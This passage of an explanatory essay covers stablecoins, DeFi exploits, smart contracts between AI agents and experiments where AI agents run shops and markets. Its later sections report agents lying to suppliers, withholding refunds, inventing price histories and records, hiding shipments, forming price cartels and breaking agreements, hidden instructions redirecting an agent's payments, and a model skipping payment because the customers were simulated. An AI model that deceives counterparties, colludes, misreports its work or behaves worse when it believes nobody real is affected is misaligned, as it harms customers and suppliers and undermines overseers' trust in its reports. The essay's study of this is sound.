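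The reward makes honest voting risky. A voter who is 95 percent sure that the answer is "no" still does better by voting "yes" if she expects most votes to go that way. When voters expect others to be honest, they vote honestly too, so most disputes probably end well. But a large holder who announces a false answer can change what everyone expects. Losing bettors could read every vote on the ledger but could not appeal within the system.

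### Have the safeguards improved?

Defenders of decentralized finance (DeFi), the trading and lending that runs on smart contracts, reply that these were early or careless designs. Security firms now audit most large contracts, and projects pay people who report flaws. Many projects also wait before carrying out the result of a vote, so that users can withdraw before a bad decision takes effect. Waiting can help prevent attacks like the one on a project called Beanstalk in 2022, which lost about $180 million when an attacker borrowed enough tokens for a few seconds to outvote everyone else.

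Figures for 2025 give the defenders some support. The research firm Chainalysis put all crypto thefts from January to early December at more than $3.4 billion, but $1.5 billion of this came from one attack on Bybit, a conventional exchange run by a company. Chainalysis also found that DeFi losses had stayed fairly low even as money returned to DeFi. Although the ledger was public, Bybit's staff relied on a web page to read and approve transfers. Thieves altered the page, so the staff signed away control of a wallet while the screen showed a routine payment.

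Results in 2026 look worse. According to a headline in a news feed that carries Cointelegraph, there were about 70 DeFi exploits in the second quarter, a record number, with $746 million stolen, or nearly $11 million each on average. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that audits have solved the problem, although one quarter is too short to establish a trend and the record count could partly reflect more projects and better reporting.

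Audits can also miss a flaw for years. In November 2025 thieves took more than $100 million from Balancer, a trading platform, through an error in how its code rounded numbers. Several firms had audited the code, which was public. The DAO's flaw, by contrast, became known within three weeks of the end of its token sale. Publishing code lets people look for errors, but it doesn't ensure that they find them quickly or that the finder is honest.

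Insurance is still small compared with these losses. Nexus Mutual, one of the best-known providers, had paid about $18 million in claims by 2025. Its members vote on whether a claim is valid, so a policyholder depends on another token vote, this time by people whose own money pays the claim.

AI could make public code easier to check. Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues (2025), in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, had AI agents search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation, and GPT-5, one of the models, ran the whole search for $3,476. The search would barely have paid for itself, but models have improved a lot since. A developer can run the same search before launch. But many contracts cannot be changed afterward, so a contract that passes today's search must also withstand searches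 by every better model that comes later.

### Contracts between AI agents

Some designers want AI agents to trade with each other through smart contracts. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) describes a system for selling data and creative work. One agent asks for a dataset, the other proposes license terms in a standard format, and they may bargain. The buyer accepts the terms by creating a permanent token on the ledger that contains them, then pays and receives the data. Muttoni and Zhao belong to the foundation behind the blockchain they recommend, and they do not report a trial of the system.

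Executable terms are unlikely to eliminate disputes over ambiguity, though Muttoni and Zhao write that they do. In one of their examples, an agent licenses a style guide and owes royalties if it later sells work "inspired by" the guide. Once a royalty is known to be due, the program can divide the payment exactly, but it cannot determine whether a picture was inspired by the guide. They also concede that tracking what buyers do with data away from the ledger is difficult.

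Muttoni and Zhao therefore provide for disputes in stages. The ledger keeps the agreement and may keep the draft terms, so an arbitrator can see what each agent proposed. Arbitration on the blockchain comes first, possibly through UMA, and human courts serve as an "enforcement backstop". A written legal agreement accompanies the code so that a court has something to enforce. They say this gives agents a kind of legal personhood, but a contract cannot create a legal person by itself, so in practice a court would need a person or company it could order to pay.

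By contrast, Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants the smart contract to serve as agreement, escrow and court, because nobody can sue or imprison an agent. When one agent hires another for a calculation, the contract holds the fee and releases it when it receives a mathematical proof that the work is correct. This should work well for tasks that a program can check, but Xu accepts that nobody has a reliable way to prove to a blockchain that an agent repaired a machine or delivered a parcel.

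Xu would make agents trustworthy partly through public reputations and deposits that they lose if they misbehave. But a cheat can easily return to these systems under a new name, so they have to rely heavily on deposits. A deposit has to exceed what the agent could gain by cheating, so an agent that could gain $50,000 by cheating on a job that pays $1,000 must lock up more than $50,000 to win the work. Courts spare honest traders much of this expense because they can pursue a cheat's other property afterward.

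Deposits also cover only harm that somebody foresaw and priced. Even Xu's proposal to replace courts needs them at the start and for the largest risks. Xu asks who would pay if a trading agent caused a crash that cost billions, and recommends holding the person or firm behind each agent liable at first, with insurance and deposits gradually taking over. Xu also wants critical infrastructure to stay under human jurisdiction, with emergency off-switches.

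A court that hears such a case will have to decide what an agent meant. Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version of this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, although its terms made them final, and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he had not intended to exploit such a mistake, and ruled for the trader. The court could examine intent because a person had typed in the price and could explain why. If a trained agent had chosen the price during the trade, its developer might never have considered that situation, and the court would have had to judge the bargain by its terms and effects.

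## A broken dollar peg in 2023: what a central bank adds to private money

A smart contract can hold tokens but not the dollars in a bank account. People who trade on blockchains therefore use stablecoins, tokens that issuers try to keep at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar. In March 2023 the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, fell to 86 cents over a weekend. It recovered after American authorities guaranteed the deposits at a failed bank that held part of USDC's reserves.

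### What a central bank supplies

*Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes what central banks do for markets. A central bank tries to keep the currency's value steady. It also lends to sound banks in a panic and provides the money banks use to pay each other.

Suppose a customer of Bank A pays $500 to a plumber who uses Bank B. Bank A takes $500 off its customer's balance, Bank B adds $500 to the plumber's, and the central bank moves $500 from Bank A's account with it to Bank B's. The payment is then final, and Bank B doesn't have to rely on a promise from Bank A, so a dollar at either bank is worth the same.

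When a central bank lends in a panic, it keeps a sound bank from being ruined by a hurried sale of its assets. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, good loans worth 98 and deposits of 100. Depositors ask for 40. The bank pays out its cash and needs 30 more. If it can sell loans only at 70 percent of their value, it must sell loans worth 43. That leaves loans of 55 to cover deposits of 60, so the bank is insolvent. If the central bank lends it 30 against the loans, the bank still has loans of 98 and owes 90. But the central bank has to be able to tell quickly that the loans are good.

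### Money that nobody has to check

Most people accept a bank deposit as payment without looking at the bank's loans. In *Making Money*, Gorton, Ross and Ross describe such money as accepted "no questions asked", a phrase they credit to the economist Bengt Holmström. When money isn't accepted this way, people have to investigate what backs each payment, and the payer may still know more about it than the recipient.

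American shopkeepers had this problem before the Civil War, when many private banks issued their own notes. They consulted printed guides that listed the discount on each bank's notes and warned of forgeries. In New England, the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system for notes from 1825 to 1858. BIS reports that it also stamped the notes of failed banks in red ink.

Money works best when its users don't read anything, so it seems to be an exception to the argument for legible records. Its users don't need to read the records because others do it for them. Supervisors examine the banks, an insurer covers small deposits, and the central bank is ready to lend. Money and Banking's *Why private money needs a central bank* argues that these protections reinforce each other, and that bank deposits would stop working as money without them.

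Holmström goes further and argues that opacity can be useful. The diamond company De Beers sold stones in packets that buyers could not pick through, which saved everyone the work of inspecting them. Similarly, when the assets behind money are hard to inspect, nobody gains an advantage by inspecting them.

The Bank of Amsterdam shows the risk of secrecy. Merchants across Europe settled debts in its money after 1609, and the bank kept its books secret. In 1776 Adam Smith reported that people in Amsterdam firmly believed every guilder was backed by coin or bullion in the bank's vaults. But the bank was also lending to the Dutch East India Company, and these growing loans helped ruin the bank in the 1780s. Secrecy may have prolonged the use of its money, but it also prevented outsiders from stopping the loans.

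### USDC's weekend

Circle, the company that issues USDC, backed the tokens with short-term government debt and bank deposits. Large institutions could return tokens to Circle for a dollar each, but most other holders could only sell them on an exchange. One of Circle's banks was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

Anyone could have found SVB's main weakness in its annual report. The bank carried about $91 billion of bonds at cost, but they were worth some $15 billion less, a shortfall nearly as large as its entire equity. Most depositors reacted only after 8 March 2023, when SVB announced a loss on other bonds and a plan to raise capital. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

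*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) uses trading data and the public ledger to reconstruct what happened to USDC. The table follows the paper's timeline, in Eastern time.

| When | Event | What holders still could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 March | Circle names SVB as one of its banks | How much money it keeps there |
| Friday, 11:37 a.m. | Regulators take over SVB | Whether Circle got its money out |
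| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Circle says that $3.3 billion, about 8 percent of its reserves, is stuck at SVB | How much it will recover, and when |
| Saturday | Circle limits redemptions to banking hours and promises to cover any shortfall | Whether it can raise the money |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | Authorities guarantee all SVB deposits, and the price recovers sharply | How soon Circle will clear the backlog |
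| Monday | Circle redeems tokens again, and USDC returns to a dollar | |

If Circle had lost all $3.3 billion from its roughly $40 billion in reserves, the rest would have covered 92 cents per token. A price of 86 cents could still make sense, because holders who redeemed early at a dollar would leave less for everyone else. If half had done so, Circle would have had $16.7 billion left for the other $20 billion of tokens, or about 84 cents each. Each holder therefore had a reason to redeem before the others, as in a private credit fund with a stale valuation.

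Circle was a private company, so holders could not check its promise to cover the loss. A filing in April 2025 showed that its equity at the end of 2023 was $340 million, about a tenth of the money stuck at SVB. The figure dates from nine months after the crisis, but it suggests that Circle would have needed help from outside investors.

Everyone could watch tokens being redeemed on the public ledger, but it did not record what Circle had in its banks. Redemptions peaked shortly before Circle's announcement on Friday night, and Du and colleagues think some traders may have known more than others.

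USDC's price recovered sharply on Sunday evening, before Circle had resumed redemptions, which is good evidence that the guarantee mattered. The Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced the guarantee jointly with the Fed, so it was not the work of the central bank alone. It protected Circle as a depositor rather than the people who held USDC.

### Trouble at other stablecoins

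Smart contracts spread the trouble to stablecoins that had no money at SVB. One contract exchanged USDC for another stablecoin, Dai, one for one, to keep Dai at a dollar. When USDC fell, traders used the contract to get rid of it, depositing about a billion tokens on both Friday and Saturday, until they reached the contract's daily limit. Dai's price fell too, although its collateral was still worth more than the Dai in circulation.

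Anyone reading the code could have seen that the contract would accept USDC at full price even as it fell. On Saturday, members of the organization behind Dai approved a lower limit in about two hours, but the organization's rules delayed the change by 48 hours, until Monday. Such delays protect users from a hostile vote, but this one also left a known mistake in place for most of the turmoil.

Tether, the largest stablecoin, rose slightly above a dollar that weekend, though its reserves are riskier than USDC's in some ways. Liberty Street Economics' *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026) reports that corporate bonds, gold, Bitcoin, loans and other investments made up nearly 24 percent of Tether's reserves at the end of 2025. The run on USDC, the more open issuer's coin, is weak evidence for opacity, because Tether said that it had no money at SVB, which gave holders a good reason to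 prefer it.

The guarantee also meant that nobody who kept USDC until Monday lost money on Circle's decision to leave $3.3 billion in one bank. A rescue can remove the loss that would have corrected a mistake, but Circle changed its reserves anyway. By April it held more than 90 percent of its cash at the largest global banks, and its main reserve fund had moved heavily into repos, the short-term secured loans that Lehman had disguised as sales. By late 2025 about 77 percent of the fund's repos were of a type that usually ends up financing borrowers such as hedge funds. Liberty Street Economics concludes that Circle became less exposed to interest rates but more exposed to the failure of a borrower.

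### AI agents that hold and spend money

Stablecoins are still small compared with bank deposits. About $320 billion of them existed at the end of May 2026, according to the BIS, and people used them mainly to trade crypto. Some developers expect AI agents to become another large group of users. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) calls stablecoins a plausible basis for payments that agents may need to make frequently, automatically and almost instantly.

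Agents already make such payments through x402, a standard that lets a website charge for each request. BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten* cites the research firm Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million transactions triggered by AI systems. Most were tiny payments for computing or access to models, so the count is a poor measure of how much money agents spend.

An agent with its own wallet must keep enough money there for its busiest moment. Suppose 100 agents each need up to $50, but only 20 are ever busy at once. Separate wallets would tie up $5,000, while a shared pool would need only $1,000. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes such a pool and estimates savings of 52 to 77 percent in simulations. The agents would pay with claims on the pool, much as people pay with bank deposits. If all 100 were busy at once, the pool would run short. In *AgentBank*, outside payments that the pool can't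 cover wait in a queue and eventually expire, whereas a sound bank could borrow from its central bank.

Central-bank researchers have also tested whether a model could manage a bank's payments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) told OpenAI's o3 model that it had $10, two pending $1 payments, and a chance that an urgent $10 payment would arrive next. The model held back the small payments. It also made sensible choices in the other simple scenarios, but became slightly less consistent as the scenarios grew more complicated.

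These tests involved one model and no real money. The behavior of many such models together may be a harder problem. A bank saves money by delaying its payments until others have paid it, but if every bank waits, nobody gets paid. Aldasoro and Desai leave the interaction of several agents to later research.

### Could agents make bank runs faster?

In November 2026 the Fed governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could notice a sign of trouble and move deposits at once, so a run might unfold in minutes. He also said that large banks were already finding agents in customers' accounts and could not verify the agents' authority, but he gave no count of incidents, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 percent of contacts in a Fed survey named AI as an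 important risk to the financial system, though this figure reflects concern about AI in general, not the speed of withdrawals.

Other estimates concern agents that look for better interest rates. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 percent on average, to accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The warning is a forecast, and nobody appears to have measured an outflow caused by agents. Households would gain from such a move, and a bank that lost their cash this way would be facing competition rather than a panic.

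JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America had restricted outside AI agents by October 2026. The banks profit from cheap deposits, but they also have a real security problem. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that a fraudster could empty an account by giving an agent hidden instructions, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

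Even without AI agents, SVB's customers withdrew $40 billion in a day, and the bank expected them to ask for about $100 billion more the next day. It could not move its bonds to the Fed quickly enough to borrow against them. If AI agents sped up withdrawals, banks that had not already placed collateral with the central bank would have even less time to do so.

Agents could also change whether people ask questions about money. Reading the footnotes of every bank's accounts is too much work for most depositors but easy for an agent. Agents might have found SVB's losses months earlier, while the bank still had time to raise capital, but they might also have all withdrawn their customers' deposits on the same afternoon. Deposit insurance would reduce this danger for small accounts, because an agent has little reason to withdraw money its customer can't lose.

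### Programs that read the central bank

People also need to know what a central bank intends to do. Since 1994 the Fed has announced its interest-rate decisions in short public statements. Before that, traders had to infer them from its market trades. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005), Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson found that the statements affected long-term bond yields much more than the rate changes did.

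Trading programs can respond to a Fed announcement before a person has read its first sentence. On 18 September 2013 the Fed surprised investors by not reducing its bond purchases. Trading in Chicago responded within a few milliseconds of the 2 p.m. release, apparently sooner than the news could have traveled from Washington. The data firm Nanex concluded that somebody had placed the decision on computers near the exchange beforehand. The Fed then questioned news organizations about how they handled its announcements.

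Longer documents are harder to interpret. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 examined how share prices responded to the minutes of Fed meetings. After 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, the move in the first 15 seconds became a better guide to the direction of prices after 15 minutes. This is consistent with programs now interpreting the minutes quickly, but the Fed publishes minutes only eight times a year, and trading changed in other ways over the same period.

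### Should a model set interest rates?

The economist Milton Friedman liked to suggest that a computer could replace the Fed. He had in mind a simple rule for the supply of money. The best-known rule for interest rates comes from John Taylor (1993):

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. With inflation of 3 percent and an output gap of 1 percent, the rule gives a rate of 6 percent. If the gap is really −1 percent, it gives 5 percent. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the rule gives quite different rates with the data available at the time than with later revisions. But everyone can see which number is in dispute. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Fed to publish a rule and explain any departure from it, but the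 bill never became law.

A learned model could use far more data than Taylor's rule and might forecast better. Supporters could add that nobody can threaten to dismiss it, whereas President Trump tried to remove the Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. But a politician could pressure whoever chooses the model's data and instructions, and outsiders would find this harder to see than an attempt to fire someone.

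In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper difficulty that resembles Goodhart's law. Once policy changes, people may stop behaving as they did in the model's data. Markets could also mislead the model. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford showed that a central bank can't safely rely on private forecasts alone. If everyone expects the bank to bring inflation back to 2 percent, forecasts will stay at 2 percent and won't show what the bank needs to do to get there. This circularity would be stronger if a policy model took its information from prices set by trading programs that were predicting the model.

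Publishing the model would let traders run it and predict its next decision, but they still might not learn why it had raised rates or what would make it change course. A borrower considering a 20-year loan needs some idea of both, and so does a legislator judging whether the central bank is doing its job.

The case for models as advisers is stronger. In November 2025 Barr argued that central banks should speed up their own use of AI, according to Orrick's *Fed's Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025). In a speech summarized by Yardeni Research (2026), another governor, Christopher Waller, said AI speeds up the Fed's work of combining reports from its business contacts. A model could miss a single report of a new problem among hundreds of routine ones. Officials can check for this by reading a sample of the originals, as long as the contacts keep writing for human readers.

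## Experiments in which AI agents run shops and markets

When a central bank takes advice from a model, people still make the decision, but since 2025 researchers have let AI agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which deals to accept. Although the experiments are small and many are simulations, they give some direct evidence of how agents treat accounts, refunds and promises.

### A shop in an office kitchen

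In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, set prices, email a wholesaler (played by Andon Labs) and chat with customers. It also kept notes on the shop's balances, because the full history was too long for it to process at once.

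The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

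Claudius's notes were in plain English but not always true. On 1 April, after claiming to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, it recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it the confusion was an April Fool's joke. Anyone could read the entry, but checking it required evidence from outside the agent, such as the security staff's account.

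A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database and an inventory system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, though the models had also improved.

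Anthropic also added an agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. In one message the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, a small error that anyone reading the message could find by subtraction.

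People enforced the rules throughout. Neither agent objected to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law prohibits such contracts. Claudius could not buy stock without a human's approval. It did worse with people outside Anthropic. When the company lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ran out of money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

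### A shop on a San Francisco street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real store, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna, which was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had a budget of $100,000, chose the stock and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants up front that their boss would be an AI, and failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna later bought too many candles repeatedly and told callers it had ordered tea, which the store doesn't sell. The article also mentions missing price tags.

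Andon Labs itself took on the most important obligations. Its founders signed the lease, and the company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In September, a newspaper headline carried in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a store with no customers that was losing money fast. An ordinary lender might have stopped funding it. But Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that Andon Labs wanted to learn what an agent can handle more than it wanted a profit. The losses therefore did not have their usual effect.

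### A simulated year of vending

Simulations allow many more trials. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Its instructions state that only its final bank balance counts.

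GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, at $15,515. The table shows results for some other models and the conduct testers found in their logs.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, denied agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
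| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

The last three rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it was also buying from competitors, and got a 40 percent discount.

Dishonesty does not clearly explain which models earned most. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, which scored lower than its predecessors. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned less than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

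A person could often tell from the logs what had happened. Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in a year-end note, and Grok 4.7 wrote down its concealment of duplicate shipments as a policy. But one run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so reading them all at 30 seconds each would take 25 to 50 hours. Only the testers had the logs, and suppliers saw just the emails they received, which contained the lies. In a real market the log would belong to the firm, and a cheated supplier would probably need a court order to see it, much as the examiner of Lehman needed legal powers to read its internal emails.

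### Agents on both sides of the sale

In December 2025 Anthropic tested a market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received $100 to spend. Their agents posted offers and haggled in a shared chat channel without consulting anyone. In the market that counted, where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterward to hand over the goods, so the deals relied on colleagues keeping their word.

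Anthropic also ran three markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus. Across the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given a median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

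The employees did not notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Every offer was in plain English, but a seller who read the whole negotiation over her bike would not have learned that another agent would have got $27 more. She could learn that only by comparing her result with those in the other markets, which a real seller cannot do. The volunteers all worked for one company and many were having fun, so they may have been easier to please than most customers.

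Microsoft built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents looked for restaurants or home repairs, messaged businesses, compared their proposals and paid through the platform. Nobody delivered a meal or a repair, so the test could not show whether agents kept their promises after payment.

The agents tended to take the first acceptable proposal. Across the models tested, answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Some businesses also tried to manipulate customers with fake credentials or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, but the strongest hidden instructions redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the manipulator. All the models tested are now old.

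This kind of bias can distort prices as well as individual purchases. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes need not distort prices if they are independent and cancel out, but systematic mistakes can stop prices from reflecting what people want. If most customers' agents take the first offer, a restaurant earns more by answering faster than by cooking better. Prices then direct money into faster replies, even if every restaurant's accounts are accurate.

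### High prices that nobody agreed on

Competing agents can also keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two shops buy water for $1 a bottle. At $3, each sells 50 bottles a week and makes $100. If one cuts its price to $2.50, it sells 110 bottles and makes $165 in the week before the other responds. Then both charge $2, sell 60 bottles each and make $60 a week. The cut earns the first shop an extra $65 once and costs it $40 in every later week, so after two weeks of low prices it has lost more than it gained. Each shop can work this out by watching the other's price.

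Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. The programs started with no information about the market and learned by trial and error from past prices and their own profits. They earned roughly 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned gradually to the high price.

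Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many for a real shop to run. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds in a similar market. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not message each other. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more.

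The agents also wrote plans for themselves, and these plans helped the researchers identify fear of a price war as one cause of the high prices. A competition official who read the same plans could conclude that the firm wanted to avoid a price war, which is legal.

Evidence from real markets is harder to get. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

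It is still unclear why trial-and-error programs end up at high prices. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that the programs explore too little. A program that does badly when it first tries a low price may stop trying it, even if that price would have been more profitable later. If so, a regulator could lower prices by making programs explore more, without having to prove that any of them was punishing a rival.

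### Why competition law looks for an agreement

American law prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The Supreme Court has said that tacit coordination, in which rivals keep prices high merely by anticipating each other's responses, is not in itself unlawful. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some contact between firms. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings or other signs of an agreement.

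The law professor Donald Turner gave the classic reason for this in 1962. A court cannot sensibly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices, because every competitor has to take them into account. Richard Posner objected in 1969 that firms can choose whether to keep prices high together, and that the law should punish those that do.

Pricing software weakens Turner's argument, because a court could order a firm to change a program in a specific way. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning programs that support high prices by punishing a rival's price cuts. Officials could test for this by feeding a program false price cuts and recording its responses. They wouldn't need to find an agreement or understand how the program works. But a program that matches a rival's discount may just be competing, so officials would need a way to tell ordinary matching from punishment.

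Existing cases over pricing software mostly involve people who agreed on prices or shared private data. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors, using software to carry out their agreement. The Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024 over rent recommendations based on landlords' private data, and a settlement proposed in 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of such data. Neither case settles what to do about separate programs that learn from public prices.

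Collusion is easier to detect when agents can send each other messages. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in charge of competing vending machines at one location and lets them email, trade and send money. In one contest, Opus 4.6 organized a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model noted, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model in its Arena test to initiate price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

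In September 2026 Andon Labs found no collusion among Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that prices were competitive. Calvano and his colleagues could compare their programs' prices with a competitive price calculated from the demand they had built into the market. Without a similar comparison, it may be unclear whether models that have stopped writing to each other about prices are competing.

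### Contracts, records and sanctions

Agents in the Arena made their own rules, through cooperative agreements and cartels, but had no way to make them binding. They could complain to the management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke cooperative agreements with its rivals in a July 2026 contest. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still finished ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000.

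In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes gave agents something closer to an institution. Agents decided how much money to give one another, and each gift was worth twice as much to the recipient. The giver could see how the recipient had recently treated others, much as a medieval trader in the 1990 model could ask the judge about a partner. Under these rules, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to be generous, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Allowing agents to pay to punish others raised the Claude groups' earnings further, but did not help the GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash groups.

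More capable models do not always cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group that could punish members for not contributing to a common fund and a group that could not. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often contributed little, while some simpler models kept contributing.

*CoopEval* (2026) compared several remedies for this problem. Contracts that automatically transferred money between players based on their actions were among the most effective. Repeated dealing was much less effective when agents kept changing partners, the problem the medieval judge's record was meant to solve. A program can enforce such transfers when it can observe every move, but it could not judge whether delivered cloth was too thin.

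*Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether rules could stop agents from colluding over how much to produce. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. The researchers then published a list of offenses and penalties, and had a program look for signs of coordination, impose the penalties and keep a permanent log. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to about 6 percent. A person could inspect the rules and the log to check why an agent was penalized. But agents with more time might find ways to coordinate that the program missed, just as Lehman's staff found a gap in an accounting test.

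### Old models and artificial settings

Many of these failures are out of date. On the original Vending-Bench of 2025, even the best models had runs in which they forgot orders or misread delivery schedules and rarely recovered, according to the benchmark site Steel.dev. The leading models now run the simulated business for a full year and end with many times their starting money. Claudius's losses are therefore not good evidence that current agents can't keep a shop's books.

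Honesty has not improved as steadily. Andon Labs found deception in Opus 4.6 but, in May 2026, none in Opus 4.8. It found deception again in Fable 5 in June and in all three models it tested that September. Newer models also seem able to deceive in more elaborate ways. Claudius made up a payment account for no apparent gain, whereas Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories to use in negotiations.

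A more serious objection is that models may cheat in a simulation because nobody will be hurt. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs quoted Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs suggests making simulations more realistic or testing agents in the real world. Luna made false statements to real callers, but its claim to have ordered tea gained it nothing and looks like an ordinary error.

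Vending-Bench also rewards agents only for making money, and its suppliers cannot sue. People who played the same game for a prize might bluff and withhold refunds too, and Andon Labs does not appear to have published a comparison with human players. So the results are better evidence of what agents do when nobody enforces promises than of whether they are less honest than people. Andon Labs could test the effect of enforcement by rerunning the Arena with a complaints officer who can read the logs and order refunds. If agents still cheated as often, courts might restrain them less than they restrain people.

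## Would AI-run markets keep these institutions readable?

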